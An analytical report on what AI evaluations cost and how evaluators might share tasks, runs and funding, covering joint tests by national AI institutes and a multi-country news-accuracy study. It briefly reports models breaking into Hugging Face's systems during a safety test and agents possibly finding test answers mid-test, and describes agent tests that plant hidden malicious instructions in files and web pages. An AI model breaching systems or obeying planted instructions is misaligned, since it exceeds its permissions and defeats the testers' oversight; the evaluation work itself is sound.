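Some grading is almost free. Cybench's software only compares an agent's answer with a hidden string of characters. Written answers need a judge, often another AI model, and the judge can be expensive. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, running the models cost an estimated $1,812. Preparing marking schemes and checking sources cost $677, and the AI judges cost $454. Counted together as grading, these last two items made up 38 per cent of the total.

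The cost of grading depends heavily on the choice of judge. Grading PaperBench costs $66 a paper with a cheap AI judge and about $830 with a stronger one. Grading all 20 papers with the stronger judge would cost about $16,600, twice as much as running the agent. *Video2World* needed no AI judge, but its graders had to run the simulations from nine agents, which took 286 hours in total on a graphics processor. Hugging Face assumes a price of $1.50 to $2.50 an hour for other processors. At that rate, the simulations would cost $430 to $715, on top of about $9,700 in fees for the agents.

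Testers' access to AI models is limited, mainly in time, and more money would not change that. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. Developers give this access voluntarily, so testers have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

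Safeguards may prevent some tests even on a publicly sold model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges set by Kassianik and colleagues. The run cost only $1.64, but it did not show how well the model could hack. An evaluator that needs to measure this has to persuade the developer to relax the safeguards.

### Tasks, environments and people

Long tasks are expensive to write. Li and colleagues note that each handmade task needs a plausible project, a solution that others can reproduce, hidden tests and a way to give partial credit. They produced 30 of their tasks more cheaply by starting from working scientific programs. They ran each program under several sets of conditions, showed the agent six of the results and withheld three for marking. The agent had to write a program that behaved the same way. This method makes it easier to produce many tasks,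 but only of one kind.

Somebody also has to check the tasks for faults. In the original version of TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the airline tasks. Li and colleagues had to fix faults in their earlier benchmark that emerged only after repeated use. An evaluator that writes its own tasks has to find all such faults itself.

A few tasks need materials that are scarce and expensive. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a benchmark in which models exploit serious, undisclosed software flaws. Its chief executive told Axios that he would have to buy knowledge of the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. The flaws for ten such tasks would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any model was tested. Evaluators could share that cost, but each additional organization that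 knew about the flaws would add to the risk of a dangerous leak.

An evaluation environment can be reused for many tests. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy et al., 2025) provides more than 2,400 research problems and tools for searching the scientific literature. The tools can hide papers published after a set date, so agents tested in different years can search the same literature. The researchers tested 57 agents with the suite, and others can test their own without rebuilding it.

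Testing humans on the same tasks as an AI agent shows whether the agent's score is impressive, but it may cost far more than running the agent. RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluator METR, includes 71 attempts by human experts. Hugging Face gives no price for these attempts, but they would have cost about $57,000 if each took the full eight hours allowed and an expert cost $100 an hour, both of which are assumptions. The computing for one pass by an AI agent costs $140 to $840, so the experts would have cost roughly 70 to 400 times as much.

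METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measuring what agents can do 99 per cent of the time would require many more tasks, and that reliable human results for those tasks would be harder to obtain. METR has also compared how much people and agents spend to achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people in a public contest to train a small language model faster spent about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

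Laboratory trials, which test whether a model helps novices do biology that somebody could misuse, have a different pattern of costs. Each trial needs a laboratory, supervisors and two groups of novices, only one of which has the model's help. Hugging Face's table of costs includes no such trials, so it is hard to say how they compare with the computing bills above. But much of the expense recurs, because people who have done the tasks once are no longer novices and each new model needs new recruits. Several models could perhaps share one group that works without AI help, if the laboratory, the tasks and the kind of recruit stayed the same.

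### Running fewer tasks

An evaluator that cannot afford a whole benchmark can run part of it instead of looking for partners. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that between 30 and 70 per cent of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none solves, does not help rank them. If a proportion *p* of agents solves a task, its usefulness for ranking is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 when half succeed, 0.21 when 30 or 70 per cent succeed, and less than 0.05 when 95 per cent succeed.

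The rule removed 44 to 70 per cent of tasks. On six benchmarks with cost data, it would cut the median cost of testing one agent from about $723 to $276 if costs fell in proportion to the number of tasks. Even for agents built on unfamiliar scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps), the best selection method for each benchmark still put about 90 per cent of agent pairs in the right order.

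The method predicted the agents' actual scores much less reliably. Ndzomga advises against using it when an evaluator needs to say what an agent can do in absolute terms. This is a serious limitation for safety tests, which often check whether a model can do something dangerous at all. The method also drops the hardest tasks, which may be the ones that matter most. Someone also has to pay for five to ten full runs before the method works, and about 15 before it is stable.

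In a stricter test, Huang (2026) replayed completed benchmarks for *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* to find what share of the tasks an evaluator needed to decide which of two agents was better. The evaluator had to make few wrong decisions and leave at most a quarter of the comparisons undecided. This required 15 per cent of the tasks in AppWorld, 25 per cent in TAU-bench and 90 per cent in SWE-bench Verified. For SWE-bench Lite, even 95 per cent was not enough.

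The two results are compatible because a ranking can be nearly right overall even if neighbouring agents swap places, and Huang's rule required a decision even between agents that were almost equal. When Huang asked only whether one agent led by more than five or ten percentage points, fewer SWE-bench Lite tasks were enough.

Many benchmarks are already too small to separate close competitors. Suppose two agents attempt the same *n* tasks, and the same agent does better on all *m* tasks where their results differ. If they were equally good, the probability of such a one-sided result would be 2 × (½)<sup>*m*</sup>. This is 6.3 per cent for five tasks and 3.1 per cent for six, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold the better agent must win at least six, and the smallest detectable gap is 6/*n*. For the 48 software tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, this is 12.5 percentage points, and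 they estimate that the true gap must be about 21 points to be detected reliably. With 24 tasks, the smallest detectable gap would be 25 points.

Srinivasan and Menzies save money by dropping weak agents early. Their preferred method, successive halving, tests every agent on a small budget, drops the worse half, and spends more on testing the rest. Testing 34 agent runs on all 48 tasks would cost about $5,400. Successive halving met their target of choosing an acceptable agent 80 per cent of the time, and cost $354, or 6.6 per cent of the full amount. An agent was acceptable if it was within the buyer's price limit and they could not statistically distinguish it from the best.

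That figure assumes the evaluator knows the cost of each task beforehand, which it usually does not. Even with a quarter of the full budget, the method found the single best agent only 60.5 per cent of the time. It suits a company that wants to buy one good agent, but an evaluator that has to report on all 34 cannot use it, because the agents it drops early never get a proper result.

### Stopping early

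Evaluators can also save money by running every task but stopping an attempt once the outcome seems clear. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that made the correct repair at step 23 and then spent another 22 steps testing it. They trained two small prediction programs on more than 21,000 earlier attempts, one to recognize success and the other to recognize failure. If either program makes a prediction with high enough confidence, the attempt stops and the prediction counts as the result.

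On three benchmarks, this saved 13 to 26 per cent of steps and changed agents' average scores by about one or two percentage points. A lower confidence threshold saved 63 per cent of steps on SWE-bench Verified, but the average error rose to 4.1 points. The predictions also became less reliable for an agent with an unfamiliar scaffold, so the method is riskier for new kinds of agent, which evaluators often most want to test.

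A time limit is simpler but cruder. In the three-hour tests by Li and colleagues, stopping every attempt after an hour would have saved about 82 per cent of the money and missed 42 per cent of the successes. The shorter limit would have made little difference to GPT-6 Astra, which solved 34 of its 36 tasks in the first hour, but Hunyuan hy4, a slower model from Tencent, would have fallen from fourth place to ninth.

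### Which costs evaluators have in common

Evaluators can most easily share tasks, environments and human attempts, which are expensive to produce but cost no more to produce when another evaluator uses them. A dozen evaluators could compare their results with the same 71 expert attempts, and all of them would benefit if one repaired a faulty task. Without sharing, a small evaluator might have no human comparison group.

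However, tasks become less useful over time. New models may solve nearly all of them, or the tasks may leak into a model's training data and make its scores misleading, which is known as contamination. Kassianik and colleagues found that some models could answer many questions from an old public security exercise without the tools they were supposed to need. Sharing secret tasks spreads their cost but makes leaks more likely, so the members of a joint scheme might have to replace them sooner.

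Evaluators have to pay for new runs with every new model, and Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may all pay for much the same run. For the longest tasks, each run could cost more than $30,000. They could share one run if they wanted the same model, tasks, scaffold and time limit. If they published every attempt, a second run could still be useful, because it would help to show how reliable the agent was.

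Evaluators would have to agree on the scaffold before the run, much as ICRT's members agree on a test programme. In one comparison that Hugging Face cites, different agent set-ups produced a 33-fold difference in cost on identical tasks, so a result for one set-up may be of little use to someone interested in another. Evaluators could still grade separately, each applying its own marking scheme to complete records of what the agent did and paying only for its own judge.

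When several evaluators have to test a model through the same limited connection, a joint run would use the connection's capacity once instead of several times. In the few days before a release, that could matter more to them than saving on fees. Sharing money would not give evaluators permission to test a model, however.

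## How do AI evaluators already share work and money?

Public institutes from nine countries and the European Union have run three joint tests of AI models since 2024. Broadcasters from 18 countries have graded AI assistants' answers about the news, and evaluators in several countries use the same free software. These groups share labour, tasks and methods, but none seems to have a common budget for tests.

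### Joint tests by public institutes

The institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The British technology ministry, DSIT (2025), announced in December 2025 that the UK had become the Network's coordinator.

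*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three tests, based on the published reports.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Trial run on three benchmarks | Safeguards in different languages; hacking | AI agents: fraud, leaks of private data, hacking |
| **Models** | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language tests | Two unnamed models in each part |
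| **Languages** | 14 in one benchmark | 10 | 9 |
| **Leaders** | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| **Others on record as running models** | None | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |

In the trial run, the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. In February 2025 the institutes tested whether models were also less safe in other languages. They started with 699 English prompts from three public datasets (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Some were requests for help with a crime, a breach of privacy or a copyright violation, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions.

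The institutes translated the prompts or corrected machine translations, producing more than 6,000 new prompts in nine languages. Singapore's institute ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, its open-source testing software. A third AI model graded the answers. Each institute then had people grade the answers in one to three languages, using a guide that Singapore had written.

This division of work made sense. Testing two models on 699 prompts in ten languages produces at most about 14,000 short answers, which cost little to generate. People who can judge whether an answer in Farsi or Kiswahili would help a criminal are harder to find, and Singapore would have had to hire them for several languages if it had worked alone. The institutes seem to have divided the tasks rather than the total cost. Presumably Singapore paid for most of the computing and each partner paid for its own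 translators and graders.

On average, one model gave acceptable answers to 85.1 per cent of prompts and the other to 73.7 per cent. Results were slightly worse in most other languages than in English, although the models protected privacy less well in English. Both models were weakest against attempts to trick them.

The AI judge disagreed with the human graders on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 18.9 per cent in Japanese and 15 per cent in Telugu. This usually happened because a model opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the answer.

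Canada's graders objected to some of the prompts. The graders had translated the prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, but judged the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One copyright prompt was about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the prompt did not test whether a model would help someone there break the law. The graders urged the other institutes to consider local law and culture when choosing prompts for the next joint test. The Eurotests had a similar problem in the 1960s, when the organization running a test applied its own country's standards.

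### Testing agents together

For the July 2025 test, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each language and 132 simulated tools, such as a mock search of the software site GitHub. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks were open requests to commit fraud. Others were innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. An agent passed if it refused the fraud, or did the innocent task without obeying the hidden instruction.

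One model passed 46 per cent of tasks on average and the other 23 per cent. Both scores were much lower than those in the earlier test of written answers, though the comparison is rough because the models and subjects had changed. Each model attempted the tasks only once in each language, so a gap of two percentage points between languages meant a difference of about three tasks.

Graders often disagreed about what was safe. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent could send someone's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it. The AI judges did worse than in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Even in the best case, a small evaluator using one of these judges to save money would have reached a different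 verdict than a human grader on about one task in seven.

France's institute also saw a flaw in the instructions for the AI judges. Each judge was told to work out what kind of task the agent had received, which the testers already knew, and then to grade the agent. France wrote a version that replaced the first question with one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which helps to distinguish a safe agent from one that merely cannot use its tools. France tried its version on a model it ran itself, so it did not have to persuade the other institutes first. South Korea ran its own variations too, and found that larger models generally behaved more safely, with one exception.

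The UK led the hacking tests, which it ran with Australia and the EU's AI Office. All three started with ten attempts at each task and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied different settings, so together they could try more variations than one institute would probably have paid for. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

Some of their findings could save other evaluators money. Ten attempts gave hardly more certainty about a model's success rate than five, so an evaluator could have halved its bill by stopping at five. One model used up its token limit in 81 per cent of its failures on the Cybench hacking challenges, but doubling the limit barely improved its score. The models gained little beyond about 1 million tokens.

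That last result may be out of date. Newer agents seem to make better use of a large budget, judging by the late successes in Li and colleagues' three-hour tests.

### Who controls a joint test?

Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three tests. For the agent test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and its staff are among the report's authors. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform, and the graders followed Singapore's guide, so Kenya did not decide how its tasks were scored. Nothing on record gives Kenya the right to run the test again.

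Adan and colleagues want every participant to lead at least one topic, including its scoring, and to have its own access to models and computing. They acknowledge that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that Canada may have chosen a smaller role, as possibly did Kenya. Canada is rich, so lack of money alone does not explain who runs the models.

If nine institutes each ran their own copy of a test, each would have more control, but they would lose much of the saving from sharing it. Letting each institute lead a different topic would spread control without repeating the work.

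Kenya depends less on Singapore for the February language test than for the agent test, because the prompts are public and anyone can download both models. Kenya's institute could repeat the February test itself if it had the computing power. It has permanent staff and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computers.

### A common guide to methods

By October 2026 the Network had published no further joint tests, and its members had turned to writing guidance. They completed their first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

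*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for outside evaluators who use existing benchmarks and automatic grading. The network's members advise evaluators to start with small runs, keep complete records and check AI judges against human graders on a sample of answers. They recommend scoring every model the same way, but allow evaluators to adapt the prompts to a model when measuring the best it can do.

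An evaluator that adjusts its prompts should report results on different tasks from those it used to adjust them, because reusing the same tasks would inflate the score. The members suggest using two to five tasks for first trials, 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments and 20 to 30 per cent for the final result. They call these percentages a rule of thumb and say the number of tasks matters more.

If an evaluator with a small benchmark of 100 tasks followed the advice, it would have only 20 to 30 left for the result. It would avoid one kind of error but could no longer distinguish most competing models.

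The members leave open which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. These are probably the questions small evaluators most need answered. France's institute has offered a partial answer, suggesting that evaluators first identify the decision a test should inform and run light tests to see whether a fuller one is worthwhile. The guide also doesn't cover tests of agents or trials with human volunteers, which are among the most expensive kinds. The members plan to focus on agents next.

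AI evaluators have not settled how much to publish, either. Canada's institute favours openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on the website of ISED, the country's industry ministry. But it would withhold dangerous details and, to limit contamination, a large part of each set of test questions. It suggests that impartial bodies, including the Network's members, could hold the secret questions. How many questions to keep secret is still in dispute.

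In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that reports should state a test's purpose, methods and uncertainty. They had not settled how far evaluators should be free to depart from a standard report template, or whether every test needs a theory of how the measured ability could cause harm.

Members also have different reasons for taking part. The American standards agency, NIST, says its AI centre wants the Network to advance practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members could still agree on how to calculate an error rate, but these differences could make it harder to agree on which answers are harmful.

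### Shared software

AISI also provides Inspect, a free framework for running evaluations, with a public collection of ready-made tests. The software sends tasks to a model, handles errors and records the results, so an evaluator can run a standard benchmark without programming it again. Singapore's Moonshot does much the same. A public institute pays most of the development cost of each tool, while users choose their own tests and pay for their own model runs.

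In the joint hacking tests, the UK suggested code that converted the output of different models to Inspect's standard format. The institutes also used a version of Cybench written by the US government's AI centre, although the United States did not take part in that round. An evaluator can benefit from shared software without joining a group or meeting the people who wrote it.

Free riding does little harm here, because another user costs AISI almost nothing and may find a fault nobody else has noticed. Common software also makes it easier to repeat someone else's test. But a fault in a shared benchmark, like the one in TAU-bench's airline tasks, can mislead everyone who uses it. Users also depend on AISI to keep maintaining Inspect, though they have no say in its budget.

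### Groups of independent evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum describes itself as a collaborative network of independent evaluation organizations working in the public interest. Speakers at its launch included people from the evaluators Transluce and AVERI. The Forum's main product is AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. Nothing in the launch announcement suggests that the members pool money or run tests together.

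Under AEF-1, as Adan and colleagues summarize it, an evaluator needs enough access to the model, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and enough time. It must also be free to choose its methods and decide how to present its findings. A common standard could help small evaluators bargain with developers. An evaluator that refuses to work with only two days' access may lose the job to a competitor that accepts those terms, but not if both insist on the same minimum.

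AEF-1 includes no funding for the computing it requires. Adan and colleagues examined eight evaluations with an African evaluator and found that none documented all of the standard's minimum conditions. They add that few academic evaluations anywhere would do so. In their view, most such standards come from organizations that already had the necessary resources and may have assumed that others did too.

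Other groups also focus on methods. NTI, an American organization concerned with nuclear and biological threats, has a working group on making biology test results comparable (NTI, 2026). It treats a result as valid only for a particular system and procedure, including the model's tools, settings and safeguards. NIST runs a consortium with six task groups on measuring and evaluating AI, and has invited more organizations to join.

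African researchers have gone further in sharing the work. Members of the Masakhane research community worked with many partner institutions to translate three sets of test questions into 17 African languages for the IrokoBench benchmark. For another benchmark, AfroBench, they combined 22 datasets covering 64 languages and made a smaller version that others could run more cheaply. Few of these institutions could have produced such a collection alone.

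They have found it harder to get money for running the models. IrokoBench relied on five short-term sources, including computing credits from Oracle and access through an OpenAI programme for researchers. AfroBench used credits from Google and OpenAI. None of the access programmes that Adan and colleagues examined renews automatically. When a new model comes out, the researchers can reuse the translated questions, but they may have to apply for money again before they can test it.

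### One news test in 18 countries

In June and July 2025, twenty-two public broadcasters tested how well four AI assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) answered questions about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated the work, and the BBC led it. The participants worked in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025).

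The study used 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe's *Facts In, Facts Out*, an account of a conference session about it. If every broadcaster had put each question to all four assistants once, they would have collected 2,640 answers. Journalists graded more than 3,000, so some broadcasters probably repeated questions or added their own. The total works out to about 140 answers per broadcaster, which a few journalists could manage.

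The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that the assistants misrepresented the news 45 per cent of the time, and that the problem appeared in every language and country. An earlier BBC study had also found errors, and the larger study showed that they were not limited to English or to questions about the BBC's journalism. EBU and BBC researchers saw some improvement since the first study, but they warn that the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

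The study is the clearest case of many organizations applying one protocol in their own countries. It was probably cheap to run, because questioning the assistants cost little and the broadcasters already employed people who could check the answers. The broadcasters also produced a shared toolkit that sorts the assistants' mistakes into types, such as crediting a story to the wrong source or refusing to answer a legitimate question.

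The study tested the assistants of mid-2025, and newer versions may do better or worse. Broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome, since AI assistants compete with them for news audiences. The grades may still be right, but a repeat of the study would be more convincing if some graders came from outside the industry.

### Should AI companies pay into a common fund?

Developers already let evaluators use their models for free. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free tokens. Most of its money comes from donors, and a small part comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" need to give outside evaluators free access, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute,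 calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

Free access from developers could remove one of the largest costs of testing agents, but it doesn't cover salaries. An evaluator may also hesitate to publish a harsh result if the developer can end the access. Donors can stop giving too, but they don't usually have a product at stake in the test.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes an AI Assessment Fund that all the leading developers would pay into. It argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable to support enough outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of the developers, would bring together the founding contributors and provide the first money.

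A common fund would make an evaluator less dependent on any one company. If six developers each paid £1 million a year into a fund that supported tests of all their models, a developer that disliked its results could withdraw only a sixth of the money, whereas a developer that had hired the evaluator directly could withdraw the whole fee. A fund could also pay once for tasks and software that every test needs.

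However, the six developers would share an interest in easy tests. If their association chose who received the money, an evaluator known for harsh reports might never get a grant, and nobody outside would know why. An independent board could choose the evaluators, but the developers could still stop paying. The plan would be much stronger if the law required them to contribute, because the evaluators could then criticize all six without risking next year's budget.

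A 2023 proposal would have gone further by bringing developers and outside evaluators into one international consortium. Its supporters argued that there were too few independent evaluators, that they spread their efforts badly and that they faced perverse incentives. A consortium could divide the work among its members. Including developers would help because they control access to unreleased models and know them best.

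It would also give the companies influence over the organization that tests them. This problem is more serious than in a fund, because members of a consortium would presumably help choose the tests as well as pay for them. ICRT avoids it by admitting only organizations that act exclusively for consumers. Developers could still supply models and technical advice without voting on methods or publication.

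The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, takes a narrower view of outside testing. It says that third-party assessments can, "where appropriate", confirm a company's safety claims, add independent methods and supply expertise the company lacks. On that view, the developer would usually decide when it needs an assessment, whereas a common fund could let evaluators test a model whose developer had not asked for it.

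For now, company money is more likely to reach evaluators through individual contracts. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check.

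The deadline should bring more money into outside scrutiny of AI, though some of it may go to firms that check procedures rather than test models. It could also make it harder for small evaluators to keep staff, because six of the world's richest companies will all be looking for people who understand AI testing at once. A charity that has trained two or three such people may struggle to keep them.

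## Could small AI evaluators afford more by copying ICRT?

If small AI evaluators shared tests as ICRT's members do, they could afford some evaluations that are now too expensive for them. Sharing cheap evaluations would cost them more than working alone, because partners have to negotiate, meet and check each other's work even when the test is small.

### When sharing saves money

Suppose an evaluation costs *F* to build and *r* to run on each of *M* models. An evaluator working alone pays *F* + *rM*. If *N* equal members share the evaluation, and coordination costs each of them *k*, each member pays (*F* + *rM*) ÷ *N* + *k*. Sharing is cheaper when

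*k* < (*F* + *rM*) × (1 − 1/*N*)

The right-hand side is the part of the bill that a member's partners pay. The table applies the formula to an expensive evaluation and a cheap one, each shared by eight members, using assumed values for all inputs.

| | Expensive evaluation | Cheap evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| **Building the test (*F*)** | $300,000 | $5,000 |
| **Running one model (*r*)** | $2,000 | $200 |
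| **Cost of working alone, 20 models** | $340,000 | $9,000 |
| **One-eighth share** | $42,500 | $1,125 |
| **Coordination (*k*)** | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| **Cost to each member** | **$57,500** | **$16,125** |

Sharing cuts what each member pays for the expensive evaluation by 83 per cent but raises what each pays for the cheap one by 79 per cent. With these coordination costs, eight members save money only on evaluations that would cost each of them more than about $17,100 to run alone.

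The $2,000 figure for running a model is realistic for current tests of AI agents, although the longest tests can cost 15 times as much with the most expensive model. The $300,000 figure is closer to a guess, because evaluators rarely publish what they spend on writing tasks and paying people to attempt them.

Coordination would cost the eight members $120,000 in total, which might pay for a coordinator and the members' time in meetings. ICRT can spread such costs over many tests. According to Szarek, its secretariat had ten employees when its members ran about 200 joint tests a year. A new AI consortium with a single test would have to charge its coordinator's whole salary to that test.

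Adding members does not always lower the cost for each one. If each member's coordination costs rose in proportion to the size of the group, the cost per member would be lowest in a group of 13, at about $50,500. That is only $7,000 less than in a group of eight. ICRT keeps coordination costs down by having one member run each test for the others.

Few small evaluators have $340,000 for one test, so most of those that joined would be spending $57,500 on a test they would otherwise have gone without, rather than saving $282,500. Members could also get better evidence by running every task eight times instead of once. Each would then pay $92,500, compared with $620,000 for an evaluator working alone.

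### The same model in different countries

Differences between national markets are a smaller problem for AI evaluators than for ICRT's members, because developers sell many of their models worldwide and evaluators don't need models shipped to a laboratory.

The same model can still behave differently from one language to another. In the public institutes' joint test of agents, models were slightly safer in English overall, passing about 40 per cent of tasks. But UK AISI reports that English was no better than other languages in some categories and worse in others. An evaluator in Kenya therefore could not work out a Kiswahili result by taking a few points off the English one.

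Translating such a test also involves more than translating its tasks. Seah and colleagues report that the institutes had to decide which parts of the simulated tools' code to translate, and that they tried to follow programmers' usual practice in each language.

The broadcasters that tested news assistants handled national differences by using a common core of questions and optional local ones. They graded 2,709 answers to the core questions and 353 to the local ones, according to the EBU and BBC. The members of an AI consortium could split the cost of a core test and each pay for their own additions. They would share the software and the scoring method, but a member whose language nobody else used would pay the full cost of its translation, much as a Polish organization pays for testing a Polish detergent.

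### Who would pay for free results?

ICRT's members pay for joint tests partly because their paywalls stop readers from getting the results free elsewhere. Many AI evaluators, by contrast, rely on grants and publish their results openly. If one of the eight left the consortium, it could still read the same report and would save $57,500. The other seven would each pay about $6,100 more, which would give them a slightly stronger reason to leave too.

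Gundlach and colleagues say the cost of benchmarking has led to the rise of firms such as Artificial Analysis, which have the money to test many models. These firms publish some of their data but keep other information, such as historical prices, private. A paywall would suit a safety evaluator less well, because a warning about a dangerous model should also reach people who haven't paid.

Funders could pay the dues instead. A foundation that supports several evaluators loses nothing when outsiders read the results, and it has a strong reason to avoid paying for the same work repeatedly. If three of its grantees each built the test alone, it could pay up to $1,020,000, while their shares of a joint test would cost $172,500. The foundation could cover each evaluator's dues with a separate grant that ended if the evaluator left, so leaving would save the evaluator only its staff's time.

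The foundation could instead give one good evaluator $340,000 and ask it to publish everything, which would avoid the $120,000 that eight members spend on coordination. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, lists flexibility as one advantage of grants to outside organizations and weaker quality control as one drawback. A consortium is worth the extra money only if its members improve the test by choosing better questions and catching each other's mistakes, or bring in money that one evaluator could not have raised.

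Members would also need benefits that outsiders do not get. They could receive results early, see more detailed scores and request tests of models that interest them. These benefits would be club goods even if anyone could read the overall scores.

Evaluators don't need a consortium to share cheap tests, since they can publish their records for others to use. Hugging Face promotes a common format for these records, Every Eval Ever, and dozens of contributors have added results to its public collection. *Messier* (2026), a public collection of agent results, includes runs that cost its creators about $10,000 and that poorer groups no longer have to repeat. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shortening benchmarks combined.

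### Keeping the tasks secret

Every member that holds a copy of the secret tasks might leak them. If each of eight members has an independent 3 per cent chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.97<sup>8</sup>, or about 22 per cent. At $300,000 for a new set of tasks, leaks would cost an average of about $65,000 a year, or $8,100 per member. If only a single custodian held the tasks, with the same risk, the average cost would be $1,125 per member. The 3 per cent is an assumption, but a custodian would cut the cost by a similar proportion at any low rate.

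A custodian would run the tests and send the members only the scores. This would protect the tasks from careless members but not from developers. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) warns that testing a model through its developer's online service can expose the questions, because they pass through the developer's computers.

An agreement with the developer can reduce this risk. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026) is a privacy benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Whoever runs the model must promise not to train on the benchmark's private questions, inspect them by hand or keep them longer than the service requires. The paper advises against running the private part of the test without such a promise.

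*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a method that depends less on promises. The evaluator loads its questions and the developer loads its model into a secure enclave, a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the company operating it cannot read the contents. Before sending anything, each side checks a signed fingerprint of the software inside. Both must approve the code before it runs, and the enclave releases only the results they have agreed to share.

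In the pilot, the evaluators tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on secret questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's institute also used the method for its own questions about harmful content. The encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing required. But the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent, because they could not inspect all of its code and a Google service verified the software's fingerprint.

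Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code reviews delayed them more than the computing did. A consortium could handle the agreements and reviews once for all its members. For a small evaluator without a lawyer, that might be worth more than the saving on model fees.

Secret tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI, a research group, created a hidden mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with money from OpenAI. It disclosed the funding only after OpenAI had announced its score, according to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), and later found errors in some of the questions. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes keeping tasks sealed until developers have submitted their final entries, testing every entry with the same software, and then publishing everything. A consortium could publish old tasks whenever it replaced them, so that outsiders could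 check past results.

Contamination can occur even if a private test set never leaks. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five types and argues that a private test set prevents only one. For example, an agent might find the answers during the test. To prevent this, the custodian would have to isolate the agents, which can be difficult. In July 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test.

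### Testing models before they are out of date

An AI developer could easily replace a model in the time that an ordinary joint product test takes. The broadcasters were faster, but the free version of ChatGPT still changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 before they published. They collected their answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025 and published the results in October.

Working together also limited what the broadcasters could ask. The EBU and BBC explain that the broadcasters had to choose their questions further in advance than the BBC had for its earlier study, so they asked less about fast-moving news stories. AI assistants are known to struggle with such stories, so the joint test may have been easier for them than a test by one broadcaster.

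Continuous tests would remove most of the delay. Once the members had built the tasks and agreed on a method, testing another model would cost $2,000, or $250 per member, and there would be little left to negotiate. This would work best for tasks that software can grade. The news study needed 271 journalists, and some reported that checking a single answer could take several hours. Even at an average of one hour per answer, they would have spent more than 3,000 hours grading, which few small evaluators could repeat every month.

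The cost of each result in a continuous test depends on how long the tasks remain useful. If they last for 20 models, as in the example, a member pays $2,875 per result. If new models can solve nearly all of them after only five, the member pays $10,750. This is a serious risk in cybersecurity, where leading models already score highly on routine tests. Cisco's chief AI scientist told Axios that there was "a crisis in benchmarking", and the company built its own test because it had no better way to measure its new security models.

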